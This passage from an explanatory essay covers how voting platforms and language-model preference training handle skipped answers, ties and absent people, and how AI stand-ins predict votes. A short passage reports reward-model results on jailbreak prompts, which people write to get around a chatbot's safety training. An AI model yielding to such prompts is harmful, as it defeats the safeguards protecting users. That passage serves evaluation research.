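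Using pairs of votes gives those persistent voters even more influence. Suppose half the participants vote on 10% of the statements and the other half on 50%. The first group casts one-sixth of all votes but supplies only about 4% of the pairs, because someone in that group has about a 1% chance of having voted on both statements in a given pair, compared with 25% for someone in the second group. If people who leave early have different opinions from people who stay, the scores will mostly reflect those who stay. The simulation of Polis's method didn't test this, because it drew statements for every voter by the same rule.

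### Withholding a verdict

A system can also leave a question open when the votes don't support an answer. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, Mctavish and Ustun, 2025) does this for rankings. The organisers set the level of agreement required, and the method ranks one option above another only if at least that share of people prefer it. Otherwise it leaves the two unranked. Suppose ten people compare a park, a library and a gym, and the organisers require 75% agreement. If eight prefer the park to the library, nine prefer the park to the gym and six prefer the library to the gym, the park comes first and the other two stay unranked relative to each other.

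Kadekodi and colleagues designed the method mainly to expose disagreement, but it can also guard against missing votes if the organisers calculate the share out of everyone, including those who didn't answer. Suppose only seven of the ten people compare the park with the library, and six of them prefer the park. That is 86% of those who answered, which meets the 75% requirement, but only 60% of all ten, so organisers who count everyone would leave the pair unranked. Any comparison they publish will meet the requirement whatever the missing answers would have been, much like a necessary winner. If votes are very sparse, though, they may have no comparisons to publish.

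Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, combines a withheld verdict with a model that uses only the ratings people gave. The algorithm that Wojcik and colleagues describe predicts each rating as

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

It is fitted by choosing the values that make these predictions as close as possible to the actual ratings, with a penalty that keeps the values small. An empty cell has no rating to compare with a prediction, so it doesn't affect the fit. The model could predict how any rater would judge any note, but the system doesn't count such predictions as ratings.

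This doesn't remove the bias that arises when people choose which notes to rate. If a note attracts mostly raters who feel strongly about it, the model has no data on what everyone else would have thought. The leaning term corrects for differences between political sides, but not between keen and indifferent people on the same side.

On X, notes without a clear enough score stay at "needs more ratings". This is more honest than rejecting them, but readers of the post don't see them either way. Withholding a verdict always leaves the status quo in place. On X, that is the post without a correction, and in a consultation about a chatbot's rules, it would be whatever rule the developer already had. Organisers should say what will happen while a question stays open, and whether it is open because people disagree or because too few have answered.

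### People who never took part

All of these methods deal with gaps in the answers of people who took part. Suppose 1,000 residents of a city of 100,000 join a consultation, and the organisers use Halpern and colleagues' algorithm to choose five statements. The guarantee protects groups of at least 200 participants. If renters in one district make up a fifth of the city but only 20 of them join, the five statements can leave out their views and still meet the guarantee. The algorithm assumes that the people it questions are drawn at random from the whole population, which isn't true when people decide for themselves whether to join. Asking participants better questions or using pairs of their votes doesn't help, because the other renters haven't voted.

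If organisers know how many people are absent, they can include them in the search for possible winners by adding a blank ballot for each. According to Lang, when each person votes for one option, the leader is certain to win or tie only if its lead is at least as large as the number of people who haven't voted. With 99,000 blank ballots, no lead among 1,000 participants could be large enough, so every option would remain a possible winner.

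## How does preference training of language models treat ties, skips and people never asked?

Developers who train a language model on people's preferences also have to deal with missing answers, but their result is a set of scores instead of a list of winners. The reward model learns these scores from raters' choices between pairs of replies. Under the Bradley-Terry formula given earlier, the chance that a rater prefers reply *a* to reply *b* depends only on the gap between their scores. Turned round, the formula gives the gap that fits the answers:

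gap = ln(share who prefer *a* / share who prefer *b*)

Suppose developers show two replies to 100 people, and 30 prefer *a*, 10 prefer *b* and 60 give no answer. If the developers drop the 60, the shares are 75% and 25%, and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. If they record the 60 as ties, each counts as half a vote for *a* and half for *b*. The shares become 60% and 40%, and the gap shrinks to ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

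Ties shrink the gap because each one pulls the predicted chance of preferring *a* towards 50%, and the pull is stronger when the gap is larger. Each comparison has a label, which is 1 if the rater preferred *a*, 0 if she preferred *b* and one half for a tie. Its pull on the gap equals the label minus the chance of preferring *a* that the current gap predicts, and training settles where the pulls cancel out. With only the 40 answers, that happens at 75%, because 30 upward pulls of 0.25 balance 10 downward pulls of 0.75. A dropped comparison has no effect. At 75%, each tie pulls downward by 0.25, so adding 60 ties moves the balance to 60%.

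As with any use of the neutral default, the gap of 0.41 is right only if the 60 people find the replies equally good or would have split evenly between them.

The size of the gap determines how strongly the language model comes to favour one reply. Standard methods include a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the model's original behaviour. In theory, training to the optimum under this penalty multiplies the odds of producing *a* instead of *b* by e^(gap/β). With β at 0.1, a common setting, a gap of 1.10 multiplies the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, while a gap of 0.41 multiplies them by only 58. Real training usually stops well short of this, but a larger gap still pushes the model further towards *a*.

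Recording silence as ties never changes which reply scores higher when there is only one pair, but it can when there are several. Suppose raters compare proposals A and B from the running example, each treated as a reply, with the same third reply. A wins by 42 to 18 with 40 silent, and B wins by 16 to 4 with 80 silent. Leaving out the silent raters puts A ahead of the third reply by 0.85 and B ahead by 1.39, so B scores higher. Recording them as ties reduces the leads to 0.49 for A and 0.24 for B, so A scores higher.

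### Giving ties their own outcome

Statisticians have long had versions of the Bradley-Terry model in which a tie is a third possible result. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published one in 1967. In their model, a rater perceives the gap with some random error and declares a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold η:

P(*a* wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(η − gap))

P(*b* wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(η + gap))

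The remaining probability goes to a tie. This matches the idea, mentioned earlier, that people notice only differences above a certain size.

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 makes the chances of "*a*", "*b*" and "tie" proportional to three quantities:

e^(score of *a*), e^(score of *b*) and ν × e^(average of the two scores)

The number ν sets how common ties are in general. In both models, ties are likeliest when the scores are equal.

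If the 60 people had pressed a "tie" button, the four treatments would give these gaps:

| Treatment of the 60 | Gap between *a* and *b* |
|---|---|
| Dropped | 1.10 |
| Recorded as one half | 0.41 |
| Ties in Rao and Kupper's model | 0.67 |
| Ties in Davidson's model | 1.10 |

Davidson's model gives the same gap as dropping the ties because, with only one pair in the data, ν can take whatever value fits the ties. A real dataset has many pairs that share one ν. If fitting the other pairs had set ν to 1, so that equally good replies tied a third of the time, the gap here would be 0.61. The unusually large number of ties would then count as evidence that the two replies are close.

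That is a sensible way to use ties that people reported, but it makes these models unsuitable for handling silence. If most people skipped a pair because it was long or technical, the models would treat the two replies as nearly equal. Skips and the answer "I can't compare these" each need to be left out of the calculation or given their own category.

Jinghong Chen, Bill Byrne and colleagues built both models into direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024). DPO trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the language models worse at translation and summarisation, but the two versions with a tie outcome could use the same pairs without this decline. Including ties also kept the trained models closer to their original behaviour,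 as one would expect if ties pull scores together.

Ordinary DPO needs a winner and a loser, so developers often discard ties before training starts. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) start from people's numerical scores for several replies and make a training pair only where two scores differ. Someone who gives four replies 80, 60, 60 and 20 points supplies five pairs instead of six, and the training data omits her judgement that the middle two are equal.

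A single project may treat neutral answers in more than one way. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked people to rate replies one at a time. They deleted "neutral" ratings in one experiment but turned them into a reward of 0.5 in another, because its training method needs a number for each reply.

Neutral answers can also be lost when developers combine several people's judgements. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) discusses a project with 30 community organisations that collected 37,710 comparisons of images of public spaces. Majority voting turned judgements on six criteria, such as safety and comfort, into pairs for DPO. People preferred the trained model's images to the original model's more often than the reverse, but neutral verdicts remained common. A system that keeps only winners and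 losers can't learn why people answered "neutral". Mushkani points out that the answer could mean that an image showed too little to judge, that the judgement depended on the context, or that gains on one criterion offset losses on another.

### One score for people who disagree

The 40 people who answered in the example may disagree for reasons the reward model can't take into account, because its input is the prompt and the reply, with no information about the person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They proved that standard preference learning ranks replies in the same order as the Borda count, here defined as a reply's average chance of being preferred to the others.

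The proof is roughly that the best fit makes each reply's predicted average win rate match its actual one. A reply with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of winning against any given opponent, so ranking replies by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give each reply any score, and raters who compare every pair equally often.

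A reply can therefore get the highest score even if most raters prefer another. Suppose 100 raters have these preferences among three replies:

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| 40 | *b* | *c* | *a* |

Reply *a* beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 60%. Reply *b* loses to *a* by 40 to 60 but beats *c* by 100 to 0, for an average of 70%. The reward model scores *b* highest.

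Now suppose many raters skip the comparison between *b* and *c*. Everyone prefers *b* to *c*, so the remaining answers are unanimous no matter who skips. If the developers drop the skipped comparisons, *b* keeps its lead only if more than a third of the raters answer. With fewer answers than that, *a* scores highest. If the developers record the skips as ties, more than 60% must answer for *b* to stay ahead. Answers missing completely at random don't bias the result for a single pair, but they can still change the overall ranking because they change how much each pair counts.

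In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the hidden context is income. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80% of students lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10, mentioning it helps by 1.2 units on average. The comparisons show only that 80% prefer replies without the grant and 20% prefer replies with it. According to another of their theorems, no method can reliably recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Average benefit and the Borda count agree in some cases, such as when people's tastes vary in the same way for every reply.

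In this example, comparisons don't record how much people care, and low-income students are under-represented among the customers. Collecting more answers from those students would fix only the second problem.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues had the reward model learn a range of scores for each reply. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which criterion each rater had used. The replies themselves explained a 0.89 share of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness data and 0.77 when it was trained only on the harmlessness data. Training on both lowered the share to 0.53, which revealed the hidden disagreement.

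An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher for 25.1% of "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to get around a chatbot's safety training. A version that used the low end of each reply's range of scores did so for 13.4%. This version was less accurate at picking the more helpful reply to harmless prompts, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

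This method detects disagreement only among people who answered. If no low-income student had given feedback on the chatbot, the remaining answers would have agreed more, and the model would have shown a narrower range. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that the range does not measure uncertainty from limited data.

Later work found further problems with a single score. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Luise Ge and colleagues studied reward models that score a reply by a weighted sum of its features. They proved that fitting such a model in the standard way can rank one reply above another that every rater prefers. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), by Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang, analyses how far a trained model can fall short of the best achievable average satisfaction. For the standard methods, the shortfall depends on which pairs of replies developers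 sample, and in the worst case it has no limit.

### Choosing raters, scales and majorities

Developers make some of the most important choices before anyone answers. *Participatory Moral AI Is Not Neutral* (2026) examines projects that poll people on moral dilemmas and train an AI system on the votes. It names three such choices: which features of a dilemma to put to a vote, which voters to sample and how to frame the questions. If a poll about who should receive a donated kidney never mentions whether patients have children, it collects nobody's views on that feature, and the omission doesn't show up as an empty cell in the vote matrix.

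Ali and colleagues measured how much several such choices matter. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person rated five replies on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender, and the replies came from a model without safety training so that some would be offensive. On average, about three people rated each reply, and they disagreed at least slightly in 85.3% of cases.

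Different groups rated the replies differently. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. The odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher for Black than for white participants, and 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals. To see whether this affected training, the researchers trained separate models from seven base models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. The models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher in models trained on liberals' ratings than in those trained on conservatives', and 0.046 higher in models trained on white participants' ratings than in those trained on Black participants'.

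The treatment of neutral answers and disagreement had effects at least as large. The table gives the average drop in toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Ratings used for training | Drop in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | 0.225 |
| Two-point scale, neutral ratings deleted | 0.198 |
| Average rating of each reply | 0.229 |
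| Majority rating of each reply | 0.158 |
| One randomly chosen rating of each reply | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping only unanimous ratings did worst, at least partly because it left so little training data. But the amount of data can't explain all the differences, since averages did much better than majority ratings even though both supply one label per reply. An average of three ratings still reflects a lone dissenter's view, which a majority rating discards.

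More than half of the difference between the five-point and two-point scales appeared in the step from three points to two, which removed the neutral ratings. A neutral rating differs from a tie because it describes one reply, not a comparison of two. A reply rated neutral for toxicity can still be the better of a pair if the other is clearly toxic, so deleting neutral ratings discards usable comparisons. But the difference between the three-point and two-point scales was only marginally significant, and the researchers converted five-point ratings to the shorter scales instead of asking people again.

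A less toxic model is also not necessarily more faithful to what the raters wanted. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, scored the results, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 replies. The experiment shows that these choices change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show which choice represents people best.

Training on equal numbers of ratings from each group corrects for low participation by some groups, but it can't supply the views of people who took no part. Only 46 participants were over 60, and 18 used they/them pronouns. Those who did take part may also represent others like them poorly. Agreement about toxicity within each group was only between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

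The researchers also removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too fast or showing suspicious patterns, such as giving the same rating for all five qualities. Identical ratings are a reasonable sign of carelessness when someone strongly agrees that a reply is both toxic and sensitive. But a person who was neutral on all five would also give identical ratings, so a filter like this may remove some indifferent participants from the data, as if they had never answered.

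### Choosing raters by lottery

Sana and colleagues tried to correct for unrepresentative raters with sortition, the random selection used to fill citizens' assemblies. They took 57,750 training pairs from 1,394 raters in PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot conversations that also records facts about each rater. They set quotas to match US adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion, with a tolerance of 10%. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

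Many different panels of 145 raters would qualify, so an algorithm set up a lottery among them that made the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. For the "hard panel", the researchers drew one panel from this lottery and trained only on its members' 5,737 pairs. For the "soft panel", they kept every rater but weighted each by their chance of selection, so someone with a 30% chance counted three times as much as someone with a 10% chance. They showed that the soft panel's training objective equals the hard panel's objective averaged over all possible draws.

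Both versions also divide the weight of each answer by the number of pairs the rater compared, so a person who compared five pairs counts as much in total as an otherwise similar person who compared 100. This corrects for people answering only a little, which demographic weights alone do not. However, each answer from these people, including any mistake, has a larger effect.

To test the results, the researchers had GPT-5.2, a language model, generate 3,000 questions based on the 75 principles that Americans had chosen on Polis for Anthropic's experiment. It then ranked the competing models' answers by how well they followed the principles, five times per question. For the largest base model, with 8 billion parameters, the hard panel's version beat the one trained on all PRISM pairs 61.8% of the time, while the soft panel's version beat it only 52.0% of the time. The order was the same for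 two smaller base models.

Representativeness alone doesn't seem to explain why the hard panel did so much better, since the soft panel aims at the same average and uses ten times as much data. The researchers drew only one hard panel, so its members may have happened to suit the test. Every version also had the same number of training steps, so training made about 20 passes through the hard panel's pairs but only two through the full set. Cutting the hard panel's training by more than a third didn't change the ranking, so the extra passes are probably not the main reason. The soft panel's small gain is also hard to attribute, because its version, unlike the ordinary one, both used demographic weights and gave each rater an equal say.

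Like survey weighting, sortition can correct for groups that are too small in the pool. It can't represent people who are missing from the pool, and the researchers excluded anyone who had filled in PRISM's survey but rated no replies. The quotas also apply to one trait at a time, so a panel could have the right numbers of older people and Hispanic people but no older Hispanic people. People who chose "prefer not to say" for a trait had no quota for it, so as a group they had no guaranteed share of the panel.

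Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom, so a British rater sometimes stood in for an American of the same age or religion. Sana and colleagues call this a practical compromise and acknowledge that quotas are "imperfect proxies for values".

### Asking new people later

Even a perfectly representative panel goes out of date. People who were children when developers collected the ratings had no say, and those who did answer may have changed their minds. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes a way to add new participants without starting again.

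The system first learns a small set of scoring functions from many people's comparisons. One might reward replies that show care for others, and another might reward respect for authority. Each person's reward model is a weighted sum of these functions, so the system only has to learn a few numbers per person. To answer a question, the language model proposes several replies, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Later, the developers ask new people a small selection of the original questions. They leave the scoring functions unchanged and fit only the newcomers' weights, which takes little computation. Earlier research that Freedman cites found that ten comparisons per person can be enough.

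This shows disagreements that a single reward model would average away, and it lets developers choose a voting rule instead of getting the Borda count by default. Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, using six moral concerns as the scoring functions. The fitted reward models' rankings of pairs of replies matched the simulated people's true preferences 86% to 91% of the time. Juries drawn from one century usually chose the same reply under all four voting rules tested, but mixed-century juries did so on only one question out of three. The choice of rule therefore matters more when a jury is diverse.

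Freedman also shows how far a jury can lag behind the population. If the jury contains people from the last *w* rounds of recruitment, and the population's values shift by at most δ per round, old answers add an error of at most (*w* − 1)δ/2. With five rounds, that is at most two rounds' worth of change. Keeping fewer rounds makes the jury more current but smaller, which increases the random error from who happened to join.

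The method can correct for people who were too young to take part or not yet recruited, but only once they have answered some questions. The guarantee also assumes that each round is a random sample of the population, so people who refuse every time stay unrepresented. If a recruit answers nothing, the fitting formula sets all her weights to zero, so the method again defaults to neutral and treats her as indifferent between all replies. If she answers a single question, she gets a full ballot that counts as much as anyone's, because the jury uses only the order in which each member ranks the replies.

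Even if newcomers answer every question, no choice of weights can represent a concern that none of the original scoring functions captures. For example, someone might object to a reply because of its effect on animals, which nobody in the first group had considered. Freedman's simulation couldn't reveal this problem because its simulated people cared only about the six concerns already built into the system.

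## Can an AI model stand in for people who gave no input?

Freedman's method produces meaningful rankings for a person only after she has given a few answers. Other systems supply votes for people who haven't answered the question at hand. How well this works depends mostly on the data the model has about each person. A participant who skipped one statement has usually voted on others, and a committee member who misses a meeting has a record of earlier votes. But organisers know at most a few traits, such as age and income, about most of the people a decision affects, which makes their votes much harder to predict.

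All of this is imputation, and it relies on the same assumption as the older methods, that people who gave no input resemble some of those who did. Language models can also use the content of a proposal, not only the pattern of votes on it.

### Predicting a participant's other votes

On Remesh, participants answer an open question in their own words and then vote on one another's answers. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), Konya, Schirch and colleagues used Remesh to write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each set of guidelines drew on more than 1,500 Americans, about 5,000 written responses and nearly 100,000 votes. No participant can read thousands of responses, so Remesh predicts the votes that people did not cast. It then calculates agreement from the cast and predicted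 votes together, both overall and for groups such as women or people under 34.

The model fills in nearly all of that table. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for predicting missing votes, using data that include three Remesh consultations with about 300 people each. By the paper's counts, "agree" and "disagree" votes fill about 2% of the cells. With about six votes per response, the margin of error would be around 40 points.

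Remesh chooses at random which votes to ask for, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023). Among people who stay to the end, the gaps are therefore close to missing completely at random, unlike those on Polis, and a plain average of the six votes would be unbiased. The predictions are meant to make the result more precise by using votes on similar responses.

Konya, Qiu and colleagues, in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, introduced the prediction method, which they call STUMP. A language model turns each response into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. From the votes, STUMP learns a list of numbers for each participant and a way to convert the responses' numbers so that the two lists can be compared. In the version that Lequeu and colleagues tested,

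chance of agreeing = 1 / (1 + e^−(*u* · *s*))

Here *u* is the participant's list, *s* is the response's converted list, and *u* · *s* means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If *u* were (2, −1) and *s* were (1, 0.5), the sum would be 1.5 and the chance of agreeing would be 82%. Responses with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the model can predict agreement even with a response few people have seen.

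A model that is usually right about individuals can still be badly wrong about the total. Suppose the 80 people who did not answer on proposal B would agree at the same 80% rate as the 20 who did. A model that cannot tell them apart is most accurate if it predicts "agree" for all 80. It is then right about 64 of them, or 80%, but it puts B's support at 96% instead of 80%, the same result as if the organisers had counted silence as consent. Adding up probabilities instead of best guesses avoids this, because 80 people who each have an 80% chance of agreeing add up to 64 agreements. The probabilities have to be well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the people given an 80% chance really would agree.

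Lequeu and colleagues tested several prediction methods on 14 consultations from Polis, Remesh and Make.org, another civic platform. For each proposal, they checked whether its approval rate in the completed table fell within the 95% confidence interval calculated from the real votes. No method achieved this for more than 95% of the proposals in any consultation. They also used votes hidden from the model to compare predicted with actual approval within groups, such as people with the same politics. Even with the best method, the prediction for the worst-predicted group on each proposal was off by 21.7 points on average. A method's accuracy on individual votes was a poor guide to how much it distorted these results. STUMP offered the best compromise between accuracy on individual votes and low distortion.

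These tests may be too harsh. The confidence intervals assume that the people who voted on a proposal are typical, so a model that correctly adjusted for unusual voters would fail. In two of the three consultations with data on groups, each proposal had only about six votes, so one wrong prediction could change a group's approval rate a lot. But having more votes from each participant made the individual predictions more accurate and hardly improved the estimates of overall approval. The researchers also dropped neutral votes and completed their tables with only "agree" and "disagree", so participants who were indifferent or undecided are recorded as taking a side.

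Other researchers have been somewhat cautious about predicted votes. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) repeats its analysis on data with no missing votes, to check whether Remesh's predictions had shaped the findings. Organisers can also limit the effect of wrong predictions by holding a real vote at the end. Konya, Schirch and their co-workers put their finished guidelines to a new sample of Americans, 75% to 81% of whom supported them. That support was measured with real votes, although predicted votes may have affected which ideas got into the draft. Projects without a final vote rely more on the predictions. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, the reported agreement within each group came from the table with predicted votes filled in.

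### Predicting how people would rank a draft

The Habermas Machine predicts how people would rank possible group statements from what they write. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of about five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Each member writes a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second, the personalised reward model, predicts from one member's paragraph how much that member would agree with a given draft.

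The system uses these predictions to simulate an election before anyone has voted. It ranks the drafts for each member, then combines the rankings with the Schulze method, a Condorcet rule under which near-identical drafts do not split the vote. Because the system combines rankings instead of scores, a member gains no extra weight by stating her views more forcefully.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to people's endorsement of the statements. The reward model was small and dated, but it predicted people's preferences better than a large off-the-shelf model because the researchers had trained it on real participants' rankings.

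In the experiments, participants then ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms, which the machine used to write a revised version. A wrong prediction could therefore keep a good draft from reaching them, but they did not have to endorse a bad one. The model may also predict some people's rankings less accurately than others', for example because they write in non-standard English. Tessler and Evans's team suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them, and asking more questions when the model is unsure. None of this helps someone who wrote nothing, because the model predicts a person's rankings only from what she wrote.

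How well a model can predict a person's answer to a new question from their earlier answers also depends on the question. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reviews a study that trained a language model on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The model predicted missing answers well, but did less well on questions that had never been in the survey.

### Voting for members who are away

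Some groups make a series of decisions and want everyone to get their way some of the time. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) study voting rules that give more say to people who have been losing. Absences can disrupt these rules. Under one rule, Perpetual Consensus, every voter starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 after each round. The rule then deducts a total equal to the number of voters in the group, split equally among those who approved the winning option. If ten of 20 voters approved the winner, each loses 2 and so ends the round with 1 less than before.

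If the organisers record an absent voter as approving nothing, no decision reduces her weight. After missing five rounds, she returns with a weight of 6, even if she would have liked all five decisions.

When a person doesn't vote, an artificial delegate votes in her place, using what it has learned from her earlier votes. Each option has numerical features, such as how cheap or how feasible it is. The delegate estimates how much weight she gives each feature and how high an option's weighted total must be for her to approve it. For example, if she gives cheapness a weight of 0.7 and feasibility 0.3, an option that scores 0.9 for cheapness and 0.2 for feasibility gets 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69. The delegate approves it if her threshold is lower than that. It estimates the weights with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no answers, and requires that no weight is negative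 and that they sum to 1.

Shah and colleagues simulated 20 voters, 14 in a majority group and six in a minority, who chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. When voters were absent, the longest run of rounds in which a voter got nothing she approved was generally longer. Under Perpetual Consensus and a similar rule, absence also made influence less equal. Delegates brought both measures close to their full-turnout levels, unless voters missed more than about half the rounds, which left the delegates too little to learn from. Under ordinary approval voting, absence could make results fairer, because the minority sometimes won when enough of the majority were away.

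The simulation gave delegates favourable conditions. The simulated voters chose by the same kind of formula that the delegates were fitting, and the voters' preferences never changed. Whether voters were absent had nothing to do with their opinions, so absences could not bias the result as they do when people stay silent out of embarrassment or boycott a vote. To check that delegates did not distort decisions, the researchers counted how often the outcome matched either the one under full turnout or the one without delegates. Delegates who never changed a result would get a perfect score on this measure.

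*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents take part in discussions for real users who are away. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. If it judges that the notes cover a discussion's topic, it can join by itself, write an opinion for the user and rank statements proposed by other agents.

Agents wrote more similar opinions on their own than after interviewing the user on the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one, on a measure where 1 means identical in direction. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents' opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions were based on interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it suggests that agents give the language model's usual answer when they don't know the user's.

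Users can correct what an agent wrote for them, but only eight of the 91 who submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents did so. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what the agent wrote, or they may never have looked at it.

The website also has its own neutral default. When someone adds a statement, the software inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking until each agent next reviews it. A statement nobody has considered therefore starts out ahead of the bottom half of every ballot, including statements that agents ranked low on purpose, although Low and colleagues call the middle "an unbiased starting position".

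### Predicting votes from a description

*Generative AI voting*, by Srijoni Majumdar, Edith Elkind and Evangelos Pournaras, tests stand-ins for people whose earlier votes the model has not seen. The researchers asked language models to fill in ballots as real people would, based on descriptions of them, producing more than 50,000 simulated voters in 363 elections. Each combination of model, ballot type, counting rule and set of traits counts as a separate election, so the 363 come from only three sources: the US national elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020; a survey about five imaginary projects in the Swiss city of Aarau; and Aarau's real 2023 participatory budget vote, which had 33 projects.

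The researchers compared two ballots by taking each pair of options that the person had ranked one above the other and checking whether the simulated ballot ranked them in the same order. The last column below shows how well random guessing would match if everyone chose a single option.

| Vote | Options | Average match | Random single choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national elections | 2 | 84.5% | 50% |
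| Aarau survey | 5 | 28.0% | 20% |
| Aarau budget vote | 33 | 5.7% | 3% |

The Aarau averages also include ballots with several choices, which have a different chance level. Still, the models were clearly useful only in the two-way American races. In those races, the descriptions included each person's party and ideology, which already predict most votes.

In Aarau, the descriptions included the kinds of project each person had said they favoured. Leaving that out reduced the match by 18.1%, more than leaving out anything else. Organisers don't have this information about someone who has given no input. An ordinary neural network trained on the same traits did slightly better than the language models. The type of ballot also affected the simulated voters more than it affected people. Across ballot types, people's choices matched 97% of the time on average, while the language models' choices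 matched 71% to 76% of the time.

Simulated voters matched real voters much better on the winning projects than on individual ballots. Under proportional rules such as the method of equal shares, the winners matched 69.9% of the time on average. That was 31.6% higher than under the rule that favours the most popular projects, and 22.8% higher when the researchers compared the same number of winners. This is partly because cheap projects need few supporters under equal shares, so they tend to win whoever votes. When 80% of voters were removed and not replaced, 84% of the winners under equal shares stayed the same. A good match on winners is therefore weak evidence that the simulated votes reflect real voters' preferences.

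The researchers then asked whether stand-ins could repair the effect of low turnout. They used survey answers to identify voters who resembled three kinds of likely abstainer: people with weak digital skills (36.1% of voters), little political engagement (48.3%) or little trust in institutions (27.4%). They removed some of these voters, replaced them with simulated ones and measured

recovery = (match with stand-ins − match without) / (1 − match without)

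If abstention lowered the match with the full-turnout result to 80% and stand-ins raised it to 90%, they would have recovered 50% of the loss. Stand-ins recovered more for likely abstainers than for randomly chosen voters, and on average 7.5% more under the proportional rules than under the popularity rule. The practical gains were modest. Replacing likely abstainers rather than random voters corrected an average of 0.71 more projects under equal shares and 0.47 more under the popularity rule.

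But these "abstainers" had all voted, since the 252 people in the test had each cast a ballot and completed surveys before and after the vote. Even the least engaged of them were probably more engaged than most people who didn't vote. The study therefore can't show how true non-voters would have voted. Non-voters would also rarely have filled in the surveys that the simulated voters depended on.

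### How newer models do

The language models in that study, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are now old. Tests of newer models mostly concern groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 cases in which a group's answers to an opinion survey differed from the national figure. The models got the direction of the difference right in 79% to 83% of cases, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. A statistical model based on demographics scored 76.8%, and the researchers' own specialised model scored 84.3%, which was not clearly better than Claude. Claude predicted no difference in 14% to 20% of cases, and when it did predict one, it got the direction right 87% to 88% of the time.

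Even an accurate estimate of how a group leans is a poor guide to what one member thinks. Suppose 50% of a country supports a plan, and 55% of one group within it does. A model that predicts "yes" for every member of that group will be wrong about 45% of them. In *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), models used only demographic traits to predict how 189 people had answered questions about preparing for a hurricane. The typical error was about one step on a five-point scale. By comparison, always guessing the midpoint would be off by 1.2 steps on average if people's answers were spread evenly over the scale.

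Some results look better than this because the errors cancel out or the outcome was in the model's training data. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reconstructed the 2021 Czech election from voters' traits, with errors in each party's share about as small as those of late pre-election polls. But GPT-4o, which did best, was released well after that election, and its training data probably included the result. The researchers tested for this separately by asking the models about the result without giving them any voter's traits. A new local proposal has no published result that could be in the training data.

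### Too much agreement, and errors about minorities

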